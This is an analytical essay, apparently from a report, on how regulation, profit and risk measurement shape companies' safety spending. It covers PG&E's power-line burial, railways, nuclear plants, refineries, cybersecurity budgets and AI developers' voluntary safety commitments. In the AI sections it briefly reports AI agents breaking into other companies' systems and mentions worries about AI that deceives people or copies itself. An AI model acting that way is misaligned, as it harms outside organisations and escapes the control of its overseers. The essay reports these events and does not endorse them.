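| Reduction in wildfire risk | 4.5% | 7.2% |
| Cost of each 1% reduction | $425 million | $144 million |

Borden was testifying for a customers' group that wants PG&E to spend less on burying lines, but the costs and risk estimates came from the company. If PG&E's effectiveness figures are right, the lines it insulated had also carried roughly a third more risk per mile than the lines it buried. Yet PG&E says it prefers burying lines in the highest-risk areas.

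Insulating a line removes more risk per dollar than burying it, but burying has the larger net benefit where the risk is high enough. If a mile of bare line would cause *r* million dollars of expected fire damage over its lifetime, the net benefit in millions of dollars is *0.67r − 0.93* for insulating it and *0.98r − 4* for burying it. Insulating is worth its cost once the expected damage passes about $1.4 million, and burying becomes the better choice at about $9.9 million. A company following measured risk would therefore bury its most dangerous lines and insulate many others. Borden also supports burying the most dangerous lines.

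Insulated wire prevents about 97% of ignitions, almost as many as burying, when PG&E also cuts off power to some overhead lines in dangerous weather and sets others to switch off as soon as something touches them. But customers then lose power more often, which gives PG&E another reason to prefer burying. A company spokeswoman quoted in ENR's *California Officials Consider Shrinking PG&E Plan to Bury Power Lines* said that, because of the outages, shutoffs were not the most effective long-term solution.

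Borden replies that PG&E's latest proposal to bury power lines costs $126,000 for each customer at risk of a shutoff, while a home battery costs $10,000 to $20,000. This comparison leaves out the benefit of preventing fires. But Borden also calculates that, with the shutoffs and sensitive settings in place, the proposal would reduce fire risk by less than 1%.

### Which lines the company buried

PG&E used a risk model it developed in 2021 to choose 584 miles of its burying projects. The riskiest 600 or so miles of line carried a tenth of all the risk in that model, so nearly all the work could have gone there, but only 75 miles did. Another 145 miles were among the least risky lines, which together also carried a tenth of the risk. Borden's testimony also states that 64% of the buried miles were in the less risky half, but the mileages in its chart give about 51%.

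PG&E favoured dangerous lines, though much less than it could have. It buried about 13% of the riskiest group and 1% of the safest. The earlier figures make its choices look more random than they were, because the safest tenth of the risk is spread over many thousands of miles.

Some of these lines may have been hard to bury because of terrain or permits. Projects also take years, so 69% of the miles completed or due in 2023–2026 relied on the 2021 model even though PG&E had newer ones. State reviewers saw no correlation between that model's risk scores and those of the next version. A company that had followed the 2021 model exactly might therefore have buried the wrong lines according to the next version.

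PG&E ranks sections of line by risk and calls the highest-ranked fifth the "top 20 percent" of risk, which makes its choices look better. That fifth contained 70% of all the risk in the 2021 model and 97% in the next model. PG&E could therefore pick some of the least risky lines in the group and still say it was working on the top 20%.

### What the regulator approved

In 2023 PG&E asked to bury about 2,000 miles of power lines over four years for $5.9 billion (Baker, 2023). One of the two proposals before the state's utilities commission, which sets PG&E's prices, came from the administrative law judges who heard the case and would have allowed only 200 miles, according to RCRC, an association of rural counties. The commission approved burying 1,230 miles and insulating 778 miles (Public Advocates Office, *CPUC Announces PG&E General Rate Case Decision*, 2023). It expected the lines chosen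 for burial to be the riskiest on the system. PG&E now wants $932 million to bury another 307 miles for 2027, and the commission has yet to decide.

A much larger PG&E proposal is also under review. T&D World's *PG&E Files 10-Year Plan for Electrical Undergrounding in High Wildfire-Risk Areas* reports that the company wants to bury 5,000 miles of power lines between 2028 and 2037 and values the benefits at $117 billion, which it calls more than ten times the investment. CBS News' *Proposed SB 884 implementation would reduce undergrounding of powerlines, PG&E says* reports a cost of roughly $16 billion, which would make the benefits about seven times the cost.

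California now judges such plans by a benefit-cost ratio, the money value of the benefits divided by the cost. Companies and regulators have argued for a year about how to calculate it. Suppose burying a line costs $4 million, prevents $3 million of expected damage and saves $2 million on tree trimming and repairs. If the savings count as a benefit, the ratio is (3 + 2)/4, or 1.25. If they reduce the cost instead, it is 3/(4 − 2), or 1.5. An alternative with a ratio of 1.4 would rank above burying the line under the first method and below it under the second, although the fire risk is the same under both.

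In December 2025 the commission dropped its own version of the ratio and told the power companies to propose another. E&E News' *California utilities score regulatory victory in wildfire resilience fight* called this a major victory for the companies. In an April 2026 CPUC paper, commission staff recommended counting savings as a benefit. The state's consumer advocate, Cal Advocates, argued in August that the companies' method inflated the ratio.

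The commissioners voted 5–0 on 19 November 2026 to adopt new rules, according to NewsBreak's *California Adopts New Power Line Undergrounding Rules as Altadena Rebuilds*. Companies must now show that burying power lines is better than cheaper alternatives. PG&E had warned that this requirement would cut its plan from 5,000 miles to about 1,100 and eliminate all 221 miles in Calaveras County, as *PG&E Warns New CA Regulations Will Reduce Undergrounding Of Power Lines* reported. The company was arguing against the rules, which also restrict how it can recover its costs, and may have exaggerated. Still, by its own estimate, more than three-quarters of the plan would not qualify.

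### Profit and legal protection

Investors earn a profit on the long-lived equipment a power company owns. The CPUC sets the rate of return on the value of the infrastructure it has approved (CPUC, 2025). If shareholders provide half the money and the commission allows them 10%, a mile of buried line costing $4 million earns them $200,000 in its first year. A mile of insulated line earns them $46,500. Tree trimming is an operating expense, so it earns them nothing, regardless of how many fires it prevents.

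The economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson pointed out in 1962 that this kind of regulation can lead companies to buy too much equipment. PG&E's managers seem to value capital spending for its own sake. In October 2025 they told investors to expect the company's asset base to grow about 9% a year and presented a rising ratio of capital spending to expenses as good news, according to MarketBeat's *Pacific Gas & Electric Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025).

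But extra equipment makes shareholders better off only if the approved return is higher than the return they could get elsewhere for the same risk. PG&E says that financing has become difficult because California makes power companies pay for so much wildfire damage. It has cut $2 billion from the $13.4 billion of capital spending it had planned for 2027, according to T&D World's *'We are at a turning point'*. If the company can raise only a limited amount of money, each dollar earns the same return on buried lines as on insulated ones. So the profit motive favours burying lines mainly when investors will finance everything the commission approves.

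The state also gives power companies a legal reason to have an approved wildfire plan. Under a 2019 law, if a company has a state safety certificate and its equipment starts a fire, the commission presumes that the company behaved reasonably unless someone raises serious doubt. This presumption helps determine whether customers or shareholders pay for the damage. To get the certificate, the company must have an approved plan and be carrying it out.

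A finding that a company was not negligent can save its shareholders a lot of money. In November 2026 the commission was considering a ruling that would spare PG&E's shareholders most of the cost of the 2019 Kincade and 2021 Dixie fires, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom's utilities commission moves to pass electricity rate hikes, other industry-friendly measures* (2026).

Such protection reduces the company's own expected loss from a fire and gives it a strong reason to complete whatever its plan contains. PG&E has counted lines that it rebuilt after fires towards its target of burying 1,230 miles. Borden calculates that it will miss the target by 157 miles without them.

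According to Energy Safety (2026), the state office that reviews wildfire plans, Southern California Edison got permission in June 2026 to bury fewer miles of power line and insulate more through 2028, because the commission had approved less money. The fire danger had not changed. In this case, the tighter budget moved money towards insulation, which removes more risk per dollar than burial.

California's power companies measure risk carefully, but what the authorities will pay for strongly influences what the companies build. The new rules may bring what they build closer to the measured risk by making approval depend on the risk calculation.

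### Railways and reactors after deregulation

Companies have more reason to avoid accidents when it is harder to pass their costs on to customers. Until 1980 the US government controlled what railways could charge and made it hard for them to abandon unprofitable lines. Several went bankrupt, and many neglected their track. Congress gave federal officials broad powers over railway safety in 1970, but accidents increased through most of that decade. In 1980 the Staggers Act let railways set most of their own prices.

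Railways then became much safer. Ellig and McLaughlin, in *The Regulatory Determinants of Railroad Safety*, tried to separate the effects of price deregulation from those of safety rules, which expanded over the same decades. A later essay, *The Railway Safety Act Targets the Wrong Margin*, summarises their finding that partial economic deregulation best explains the improvement. Safety rules were most closely associated with better safety in the years when price controls weakened the railways' own incentives.

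A derailment destroys a railway's own wagons and blocks its own traffic. Once railways could keep more of what they saved and charge enough to pay for repairs, new track became a good investment. But railways were also abandoning little-used lines, which often had the worst track, and this would have reduced accidents even without more spending on safety. Ellig and McLaughlin worked at the Mercatus Center, which generally favours deregulation. Their explanation is also less convincing for accidents that mainly hurt other people, such as a chemical spill in a town.

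Nuclear power offers a better comparison because only some plants changed owners. From the late 1990s, price-regulated utilities sold about half of America's commercial reactors to independent companies that had to compete for customers. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared changes in safety at the sold reactors with changes at those the utilities kept. Safety improved after the sales, and the sold reactors also generated more electricity.

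When a 1,000-megawatt reactor stops, an independent owner loses $960,000 a day in sales at $40 per megawatt-hour. A utility might have been able to recover the cost of an outage from its customers, but the new owner could not. Better maintenance prevents both lost sales and the faults that can start an accident.

Buyers may have chosen reactors that they thought they could improve, so the sales may not explain all of the difference. Hausman could also measure only fairly common events, because reactors almost never melt down. A sea wall doesn't increase a plant's output on an ordinary day, and TEPCO's failure to build one at Fukushima shows that a company can neglect that kind of protection. Hausman (2014) also warned that ageing plants might become less profitable, which would reduce an owner's losses when a plant has to stop running.

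### Nuclear operators and their insurers

Each nuclear company also has reason to worry about its competitors' reactors. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the American operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It sends teams of engineers, some from other companies, to inspect each plant about every two years. INPO grades the plants, and the companies' chief executives hear one another's results in private.

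Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other* because one company's accident could turn the public and the government against the whole industry. The federal Price-Anderson Act also requires every operator to help pay if an accident costs more than the $500 million of insurance on the damaged plant. Each operator could owe up to about $166 million for each of its reactors, so a company with ten reactors could owe more than $1.6 billion for another company's accident.

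The operators also own a mutual insurance company that covers damage to their plants and uses INPO's grades when it sets premiums. The operator of a badly run plant therefore pays more, even if the plant has never had a serious accident. In this way, measured risk directly affects a company's costs, provided the grades are accurate.

Peer pressure alone did little at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where INPO had criticised management for years. In 1987 the federal regulator shut the plant after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then condemned the company's leadership in front of the rest of the industry, and its top executives left. Rees argues that INPO's authority depended partly on a regulator that could step in if INPO failed.

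Insurance also covers only part of a very large accident. The American operators' shared fund totals about $16 billion, while the Japanese government has estimated the cost of Fukushima at more than ¥20 trillion (well over $100 billion). Some companies nevertheless spend heavily on backup systems. Lochbaum (2014), in *Price-Anderson and Nuclear Safety Good Buys (or Good Byes?)*, recalls that the owner of the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania paid about $100 million for a fifth emergency generator. A spare generator can also help a plant keep running while another generator is repaired, so fear of an accident may not have been the only motive.

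### When money is short

A company's finances can change its safety spending even when the danger stays the same. Managers often try hard to meet the profit forecasts that stock analysts publish. Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel compared injury records with these forecasts in *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety* (2017). About one worker in 24 had a recorded injury or illness in years when the company met or narrowly beat the forecast, compared with about one in 27 in other years.

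Companies that comfortably beat their forecasts did not have the most injuries, although they should have if being busy explained both the injuries and the profits. Companies that narrowly met their forecasts also gave workers heavier workloads and cut more optional spending, which could include training and maintenance. Some managers therefore seem to have let safety get worse to reach a profit target.

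The link was weaker where companies faced more outside pressure from stronger unions, insurance premiums that rose more with injury claims, or more business with the government. The result for government business supports the relations explanation, since a company that wants government contracts has more to lose from a bad safety record.

Jonathan Cohn and Malcolm Wardlaw found in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (2016) that injuries also increased with a company's debt. Injuries rose when cash flow suddenly fell and declined when it suddenly improved. In 1990, Nancy Rose had found that less profitable American airlines, especially smaller ones, later had more accidents. Both findings fit the link between earlier profits and cleaner pulp mills.

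But debt is not always bad for safety. In later work with Nicole Nestoriak, Cohn and Wardlaw found that injuries fell substantially after private equity firms bought publicly traded companies, even though such purchases usually add a lot of debt. Injuries did not fall similarly when the company was already private. The new owners may simply have managed the companies better, but the difference suggests that less pressure from shareholders for short-term results was part of the reason.

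### How much to spend on computer security

In *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002), Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb published a well-known formula for how much a firm should spend on computer security. They assumed that each extra dollar reduces the chance of a successful attack by less than the one before. For the two broad classes of threat they studied, they found that a firm should never spend more than 1/*e*, or about 37%, of the loss it would expect with no further protection.

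A simple version shows where the number comes from. Let *X* be that expected loss, *z* the spending on security and *k* a measure of how well the security works. After the spending, the expected loss is *Xe^(−kz)*, so the firm wants to minimise

*z + Xe^(−kz)*

As with accidents, spending should stop when another dollar saves only a dollar, which happens at *z = ln(kX)/k*. As a share of the expected loss, this is *ln(kX)/(kX)*, which never exceeds 1/*e*.

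Take an invented firm with a 10% yearly chance of a breach that would cost it $100 million, for an expected loss of $10 million a year. The best amount to spend depends on how well the security works:

| Each extra $1 million cuts the remaining chance of a breach by | Best yearly spending | Chance of a breach afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Nothing | 10% |
| 10% | $0.5 million | 9.5% |
| 24% | $3.7 million | 3.6% |
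| 50% | $2.8 million | 1.4% |
| 90% | $1.4 million | 0.4% |

The firm spends the most when security works moderately well. If security hardly works, it isn't worth buying, and if it works very well, the firm doesn't need much. The 37% is therefore a maximum, and a firm that always spent that much would usually waste money.

The limit also depends on security improving gradually as spending rises. If a single system costing $9 million a year would eliminate the $10 million expected loss, and nothing cheaper would help, the firm should buy it even though it costs 90% of the loss. Later researchers, including Jan Willemson, found mathematical examples in which the best spending exceeds 37% of the expected loss.

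Firms may have little idea what numbers to put into the formula. Suppose each extra million dollars halves the remaining chance of a breach. A firm that puts the starting chance at 10% should spend $2.8 million a year, while one that puts it at 1% should spend nothing. Security chiefs often can't tell which estimate is closer, because attackers change their methods and many firms have never had a serious breach.

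Few firms seem to use such formulas in practice. Tyler Moore, Scott Dynes and Frederick Chang interviewed about 40 security executives for *Identifying How Firms Manage Cybersecurity Investment* (2015). Most relied on published frameworks, which list the protections an organisation should have, and few calculated a financial return. In earlier interviews, Brent Rowe and Michael Gallaher (2006) found that regulation was the largest influence on security spending, ahead of an organisation's own experience of attacks.

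Security chiefs who follow a checklist may still be taking risk into account. A good checklist includes lessons from attacks on thousands of other organisations, and following it may work better than relying on a bad estimate. It is also easier to defend after a breach, because a security chief can show a regulator or the board that the company met a recognised standard. A calculation that had put the chance of a breach at 1% would look foolish.

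### What the injury rate missed at Texas City

Even a firm with years of reliable data can measure the wrong danger. On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower while restarting a unit. Flammable liquid overflowed into an old drum and shot out of its stack. The vapour exploded, killing 15 people, many of them in temporary offices nearby, and injuring 180.

BP had been judging the refinery's safety largely by its personal injury rate, which counts falls, cuts, burns and similar accidents. The rate was low, but precautions that reduce it, such as gloves and handrails, don't stop a tower from overflowing. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigated the explosion, concluded in its 2007 report that the low rate had given a false picture of the danger from fires and explosions.

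Such explosions are so rare that managers need to watch for smaller warnings. At Texas City, there had been eight serious releases of flammable material from the same stack, and the tower had overfilled during most earlier start-ups, but BP did not investigate these warnings. It also passed up a chance in 2002 to connect the drum to a flare, which would have burned off escaping vapour safely.

Cost pressure made this worse. After BP merged with the refinery's previous owner, Amoco, it told its refineries to cut fixed costs by 25%, even though much of the equipment at Texas City was in poor condition. The site's 2004 bonus plan weighted cost targets at 50% and safety at 10%. It measured safety by the injury rate, so a manager could earn the whole safety bonus without fixing the drum.

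The Chemical Safety Board found that federal inspectors at OSHA had also given too little attention to rare disasters because they focused on workplaces with high injury rates. Texas City's low injury rate made it seem safe for inspectors to leave alone.

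## Do AI developers' safety commitments follow what governments ask for?

Refineries and power companies spend money on safety partly because an authority can order them to, whereas governments have mostly made requests of AI developers. The developers have made three large sets of voluntary commitments, at the White House in July 2023, at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, and at the White House again in September 2026. Some developers were already doing part of what the governments wanted, so their commitments may not have been only an attempt to please the governments that requested them.

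| Request | Main promises | What some developers had already done |
|---|---|---|
| White House, July 2023 | Test models for dangers, share information about risks, protect models from theft | OpenAI had brought in outside experts to test GPT-4 |
| Britain and South Korea, May 2024 | Publish a safety framework by February 2025 | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks |
| White House, September 2026 | Set up an internal safety team, an outside auditor and a board committee | Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to use independent evaluators |

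### Who moved first

Seven companies signed the first White House commitments in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The eight commitments included attacking their own models to find dangerous faults (red-teaming) and protecting their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. The July 2023 version covered only models more powerful than any already released, so a company could sign it without changing the products it was selling.

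OpenAI was already doing some of what it promised. It had reported in March 2023 that more than 50 outside experts tested GPT-4 before its release, and in April it had started paying people who found security flaws in its systems.

Governments seem to have taken the idea of safety frameworks from a few developers and asked the rest of the industry to copy it. Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. None of the eight White House commitments made two months earlier called for such a document. Before its own AI summit that November, the British government asked developers to describe their policies on "responsible capability scaling", a phrase very close to Anthropic's title. OpenAI published a draft framework in December, and Google DeepMind published its framework on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul summit opened. In Seoul, 16 companies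 promised to publish frameworks by the next summit, and a few others joined them later.

Other companies did respond to the deadline. The next summit opened in Paris on 10 February 2025, and Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and the Emirati company G42 all published frameworks in the first ten days of that month. Measured risk can't easily explain this, because four companies are unlikely to have discovered the same dangers at the same time. Some of them may have had a policy ready and held it back for the summit, in which case the request changed only the date of the announcement.

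In 2026 a developer's own measurements helped prompt a government request. In April Anthropic announced that it was limiting the release of its Mythos Preview model, which was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The news alarmed officials, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), and in June President Trump signed an order asking developers to submit their most powerful models for government testing up to 30 days before release, down from 90 in an earlier draft. In August the White House and the main developers agreed on a voluntary framework for these reviews, but the government did not publish it, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't check whether companies follow it.

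### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor what its models can do and stop them from breaking into other computer systems. An internal team and an outside auditor should each check that these controls work, and an independent committee of the board should receive their reports.

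Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, presents the accord as Washington's response to an alarming run of safety failures. AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other companies' systems. The developers therefore had new evidence of danger and a government request at about the same time, so it is hard to say which led them to sign.

Eastland reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that the industry had been calling for outside assessors while Trump's officials distrusted them. David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, had dismissed such assessments as "pseudoscience". On this point the government moved towards the position of Anthropic and OpenAI. The promise was more of a change for xAI, since reviewers had found that summer that its framework provided for no audit or oversight body.

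The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the six companies agreed on 3 December to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. They are also due to set minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have their board committees review compliance by then. But the government has not appointed a common auditor or settled on one method of testing. If each company picks and pays its own auditor, the arrangement will be the same as for the polluting plants in Gujarat, whose auditors reported far too many acceptable readings.

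A company could also keep every promise in the accord and still leave a large danger in place. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three developers that each decide how much of their computing power to use for making their AI more capable. Each gains from getting ahead, but a catastrophe would hurt all three, so each counts only its own share of the danger it adds. In the model's main example, the racing developers get through the most dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common limit on research would stretch the period to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4%. Making every developer use a quarter of its computing power for safety, without a common limit, would cut the chance only to 54%.

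The 75% is an assumption from a scenario, and the results depend on slower progress leaving time for much better safety research. Still, the example shows why audits might not be enough. The accord sets no limit on speed, so each developer gains as much from racing as it did before.

### How the first signatories did

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough check on the 2023 promises. The team divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company rewards people who report faults in its AI systems. They looked for evidence on each indicator that the 16 companies had themselves published by 31 December 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

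The average company satisfied 53% of the indicators. OpenAI did best with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple came last with 13%, or four indicators out of 30. The averages also differed a lot between commitments:

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Labelling AI-made images and sound | 92% |
| Public reporting on models | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
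| Sharing information about risks | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Using AI for society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report faults | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 17% |

The highest of these scores is misleading because companies that make no image or sound models received full marks for labelling. This gave them four indicators, or 13 percentage points of their total, without any action on their part. The lowest score is uncertain because Wang and colleagues list Palantir, a data analysis company, as scoring 0% in one place and 100% in another for protecting model weights. With the higher figure, the average for protecting weights is 23%. The overall mean rounds to 53% either way.

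Companies did best where keeping a promise also helped their business. All 16 companies published descriptions of what their models can do, which helps sell the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. None of the 16 met the indicator for helping citizens understand the technology.

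A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its promises, because the score also depends on how much evidence the company publishes. If a company keeps a share *f* of its promises and publishes evidence for a share *d* of those, its score is *fd*. A company that keeps 80% of its promises and publishes evidence for half of those scores 40%, the same as one that keeps 40% and publishes evidence for them all. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. Companies also have a good reason not to publish details of how they protect their weights, since these could help a thief. Meta scored 0% on this commitment, but it released the weights of its leading models at the time, so it had less to protect.

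A high score can mislead as well, because Wang and colleagues credited steps in the right direction even when a company did something else that worked against them. For example, Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

We also can't tell from the scores what the companies would have done if nobody had asked, because there are no scores from before July 2023 and none for companies that didn't sign. For example, if signatories had risen from 40% to 53% while similar companies outside the agreement had risen from 30% to 41%, the commitments could have accounted for about 2 points of the 13-point rise. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies should report how much a commitment changed what they did, but companies have a reason to exaggerate that.

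Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed in September averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues think the first group's ordinary practices were closer to the commitments. Similarly, electricity suppliers that joined the Climate Challenge Program early cut emissions more than those that joined late. In both cases, the companies that signed first may have had the least to change.

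### Different answers to the same promise

The Seoul commitments are easier to check, because the companies promised to publish a safety framework. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) count 12 companies that published one and name six signatories that did not. They scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave less credit for "we may consider" than for "we will".

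The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. They look low partly because the researchers compared a very young industry with some old and careful ones. The researchers therefore also calculated that a company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

The gap between the typical company and the best practice was widest for governance, which covers who makes safety decisions and who checks them. The median there was 20%, and copying the best practices would raise it to 75%. Seven of the 12 frameworks gave internal auditors no role, and most companies did not mention an executive in charge of risk. The gap was narrowest for analysing risk, where the science is least developed. This pattern suggests that companies promise little for reasons beyond not yet knowing how to manage these risks, since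 they could appoint a risk officer without any new research. They may also be reluctant to give anyone the power to stop a release.

In SaferAI's scoring, the three companies that had frameworks before the Seoul summit averaged 29%, and the nine that published theirs afterwards averaged 16%. This again suggests that a request brings in companies that are less prepared, or less interested. But Google DeepMind scored only 20%, below Meta and G42, so most of the difference comes from Anthropic and OpenAI. SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework.

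Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) contains newer grades. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI, and it asked a panel of seven experts to grade nine companies on evidence available by 3 June 2026. Seven of the nine had made the same promise in Seoul:

| Company | First framework | Stelling and colleagues' score | Future of Life Institute's grade for frameworks |
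|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | 34% | B− |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | 33% | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | 20% | C |
| Meta | February 2025 | 21% | C− |
| xAI | February 2025 (draft) | 16% | D |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | None | – | D− |
| Mistral | None | – | F |

Both sets of scores mostly measure documents, and a company can publish a good document and ignore it. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a report on its safety tests, although its framework said it would share the results. A company with careful engineers and a vague policy would instead score too low. Even so, if one company responds to a request with a detailed framework and another writes nothing, the request can't be the main influence on both.

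The comparison is imperfect because the companies received the same request but faced different pressures at home. Mistral is French, Z.ai is Chinese, and laws in California and the European Union now give some of these companies further reasons to publish. Z.ai also needed something from its own government that the others did not.

### China's permit for chatbots

In China, a company that wants to offer a chatbot to the public generally has to pass a security assessment and register the service with the authorities. This requirement, the closest AI equivalent of a pulp mill's permit, has applied since August 2023 to generative AI services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. By the end of 2024, the Cyberspace Administration of China had registered 302 services.

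China's cybersecurity standards committee set out what the assessment involves in a technical document of February 2024, which later became the basis for a national standard. A company can carry out the tests itself or hire someone else to do it, and officials may then put their own questions to the model. The document sets these minimum standards:

| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
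| People check the training data | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Software checks the training data | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| The model answers questions covering all the listed risks | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| The model faces questions it should refuse | 300 questions | 95% refused |
| The model faces questions it should answer | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |

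The last test stops a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses to discuss anything difficult. The 31 listed risks fall into five groups. The first covers political and other banned content, such as calls to overthrow the state, extremism and obscenity. The others cover discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

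The 2024 document gives much less attention to catastrophic risks. Its introduction tells companies to watch for AI that might deceive people or copy itself, and for its use in making malware or biological and chemical weapons, but the document sets no test or pass mark for these risks. A pass mark of 90% would make little sense for them anyway, because even one useful answer about making a weapon could be too many, while 100 rude or biased answers to 1,000 questions may be tolerable.

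If regulatory relations drive safety work, Chinese developers should put more effort into what their chatbots say than into catastrophic risk. The Future of Life Institute's grades fit this prediction. Its panel graded current harms partly on safety benchmarks and real incidents, and gave Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud C− and DeepSeek D−. All three received F for risk assessment, which includes testing models for dangerous abilities. Meta had the opposite pattern, with D− for current harms and D+ for risk assessment. None of the three Chinese companies has published a safety framework. The institute attributes their ratings largely to Chinese regulation and describes leaving everything to government guidance as "complete passivity".

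There are other explanations. Mistral also received an F for risk assessment, though it needs no Chinese permit. Chinese companies may report privately to officials what American companies publish on their websites, and only Z.ai, of the three, answered the institute's questionnaire. The Chinese companies may also believe their models are not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten when the institute chose its companies. The panel also found some work the permit doesn't require, including safety research at Z.ai and unusually open reports from Alibaba Cloud about its models' misbehaviour.

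Z.ai's unkept promise is perhaps stronger evidence. The company, then called Zhipu, signed the Seoul commitments along with two other Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI. None of the three published the safety framework they had promised. The governments that hosted the summit had little that these companies needed, and the Chinese government, which could withhold their registration, did not ask for a framework.

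### When signing is cheap

The 2023 scores don't fit the idea that companies keep their promises mainly to please a government. If that were the main reason, the companies with the most to lose from that government should keep the most promises. Palantir earns more than half its revenue from governments but scored 47% at best, while OpenAI, which had little government business at the end of 2024, came first. However, Palantir mostly uses other companies' models, so several commitments hardly applied to it, and OpenAI had reason to worry about future regulation.

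Signing is also a poor indicator of what a company does. Two months earlier, the Future of Life Institute had graded five of the accord's six signatories, with overall grades from C+ for Anthropic to F for xAI. Microsoft had scored 73% on the 2023 commitments, but its chief executive attended the White House meeting and did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. It isn't clear whether anyone had asked Microsoft to sign.

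Toffel and Short's theory of signals explains why both careful and careless companies sign voluntary commitments. Signing is easy enough that careless companies can copy careful ones. A company gets most of the goodwill on the day it signs, and it faces no penalty if it later does very little.

Companies respond differently to requests backed by a credible threat. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, shortly after the export controls on Anthropic. The limit was meant to allow tests of the model's capabilities (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #77*). This is only one case, and OpenAI may have shared the government's concern. But OpenAI gave up sales to comply, whereas the average company could document only about half of what it had promised the White House in 2023.

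Government requests seem to strongly influence when developers make promises and, to a lesser extent, what they promise. They explain much less of what each company then does. Anthropic and OpenAI often had a practice in place before a government asked for it, which suggests that measured risk, conviction or competition for staff and customers had already motivated them. Requests may have mattered more for companies that started later, but the documents those companies produced in response were usually less substantial.

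## What happens to AI safety commitments when governments change course?

On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Trump revoked Joe Biden's main executive order on AI. For more than a year afterwards, the federal government showed little interest in AI safety rules. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that Trump officials commonly treated fears about AI as overstated. They also lobbied against most state rules, pressing Republican lawmakers in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or abandon safety bills. But binding rules for the most powerful models began to apply in the European Union in August 2025 and in California in January 2026.

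AI models became more capable throughout this period, so the danger probably grew. A developer guided by measured risk should have tightened its commitments in 2025, while one guided by its relations with Washington had less reason to keep them. Developers mostly loosened their commitments, but increasing competition between them could also have caused this.

### A web page in March 2025

The change of president did not end the promises companies had made to the Biden White House. Under *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the White House text for the second group of signatories, companies intended their promises to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

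Three weeks after Trump won the election, Anthropic opened a web page listing 72 promises it had made over the previous 16 months, Swift reported in *Anthropic publishes voluntary commitments hub in effort to spur standard-setting dialogue* (2024). The Midas Project, a nonprofit that logs edits to AI companies' policies, noticed that by early March 2025 the company had taken the 2023 White House commitments off its website. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, then said that the company still intended to honour the commitments, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025).

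Anthropic (2025) had listed the commitments again by 28 August 2025, as one of eight sets of promises. The page, last updated in July 2026, still explains how the company is "meeting and working towards" its voluntary commitments, and now refers to newer ones, including a set made in New Delhi.

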